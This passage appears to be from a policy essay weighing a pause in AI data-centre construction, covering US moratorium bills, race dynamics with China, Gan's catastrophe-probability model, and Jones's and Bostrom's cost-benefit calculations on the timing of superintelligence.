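Rajan is unusual in wanting to limit construction partly for safety reasons. He hopes a pause will let regulation catch up, so that the founders of AI companies do not decide alone how much existential risk the world should accept. He also expects scarcer compute to make AI more expensive to use, which would discourage employers from replacing staff with it.

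Portuondo and Davidson's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026) reported in March that the Senate moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in the current Congress. Sanders has since joined Representative Greg Casar in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That bill addresses superintelligent AI directly, unlike the moratorium, which restricts the data centres that might help to produce it.

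### Rivals and construction abroad

Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue that compute is the foundation of AI, so "pausing data centers is pausing AI". They also deny that a pause would give more time for safety work. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a halt to construction slows AI, researchers have more time before dangerous systems arrive, unless they lack the chips or the ideas to use that time. The argument is more persuasive if AI development continues in another country.

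In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology promises great benefits. His plan does limit compute, but in China, by keeping American controls on chip exports. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks only an international agreement can provide the time. If China refused, he too would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

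Rajan considers the race manageable because Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, American companies would not stop all development, and he doubts that anyone could gain a permanent advantage. Gan's example gives some support for a short pause, since the follower needs 12 months to catch up. In it, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27%.

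However, the benefit depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final milestone, for example because that country can then defend the world against the other's systems. Without this assumption, the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader has finished, and even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, rather than 7%.

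If a rival is racing, Gan's results also count against the waiting periods that Amodei and Lifland favour. In Gan's model, requiring developers to use older models for research lowers the risk from the leading country's own systems from 75% to 68%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most in the final months, when systems are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread delays that catch-up by 2.9 months, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. Keeping ideas secret may therefore give the leader more time for a pause than restricting a rival's chips would.

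If only the United States limited construction, some projects would probably move abroad. The Senate bill is meant to prevent this by banning exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover jobs, subsidies and union labour as well as safety, so few countries, if any, would qualify. Almost no new data centres could get American chips, but countries that could buy or make other chips would continue to build. The bill would therefore sharply slow the growth of the world's AI compute at first, while giving every excluded country a strong reason to develop its own supply of chips.

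The Carnegie Endowment (2026), by contrast, recommends that democracies attract a larger share of AI infrastructure by speeding up permits and grid connections, though without subsidies. Its stated aim is to keep most AI infrastructure in democratic countries rather than to accelerate construction overall. But making construction easier in many countries would probably increase the total amount built.

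Competition also makes voluntary restraint difficult within one country. Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though their leaders now ask for one. Anthropic's delay is a partial counterexample, because the company postponed a major training run without waiting for its rivals. But the delay was only two or three days, which a company can lose without much harm.

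### Earlier benefits against catastrophe

Delay could also do harm by postponing medical cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right and nothing goes wrong, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people whom those cures would have saved.

Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use AI for:

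T = 1/δ − v/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life and g is the growth rate. Over 40 years, consumption would rise 55-fold and the chance of extinction would reach 33%. But if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, the same calculation gives about four and a half years instead of 40, and a 4% chance of extinction.

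Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also prevents ordinary deaths, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on this benefit and on people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 years with it. Developing it would then lengthen that person's expected life as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 96%. This result depends on superintelligence greatly extending lives and on counting only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction.

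Delaying superintelligence by a year is a different choice from never building it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so roughly that share of the people who might have benefited would die during a one-year delay. Even if we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 0.75% of its current value. An increase from 90% to 91% would be enough, and the increase Gan assumes, from 25% to 60%, is far larger than needed. This calculation ignores the suffering that earlier cures would relieve and people's preference for receiving benefits sooner, but it suggests that the value of a short delay depends mainly on whether it makes AI even slightly safer.

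In Bostrom's analysis, the best strategy is often to move quickly to very capable systems and then pause briefly before full deployment, when there is most to learn from them. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A construction limit suits this strategy poorly because it might take a year to affect research and nobody could time it precisely. A training or deployment limit could take effect within days, as OpenAI showed in September. But Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months before the final milestone, and slowing down is most hazardous in those months if a rival keeps going.
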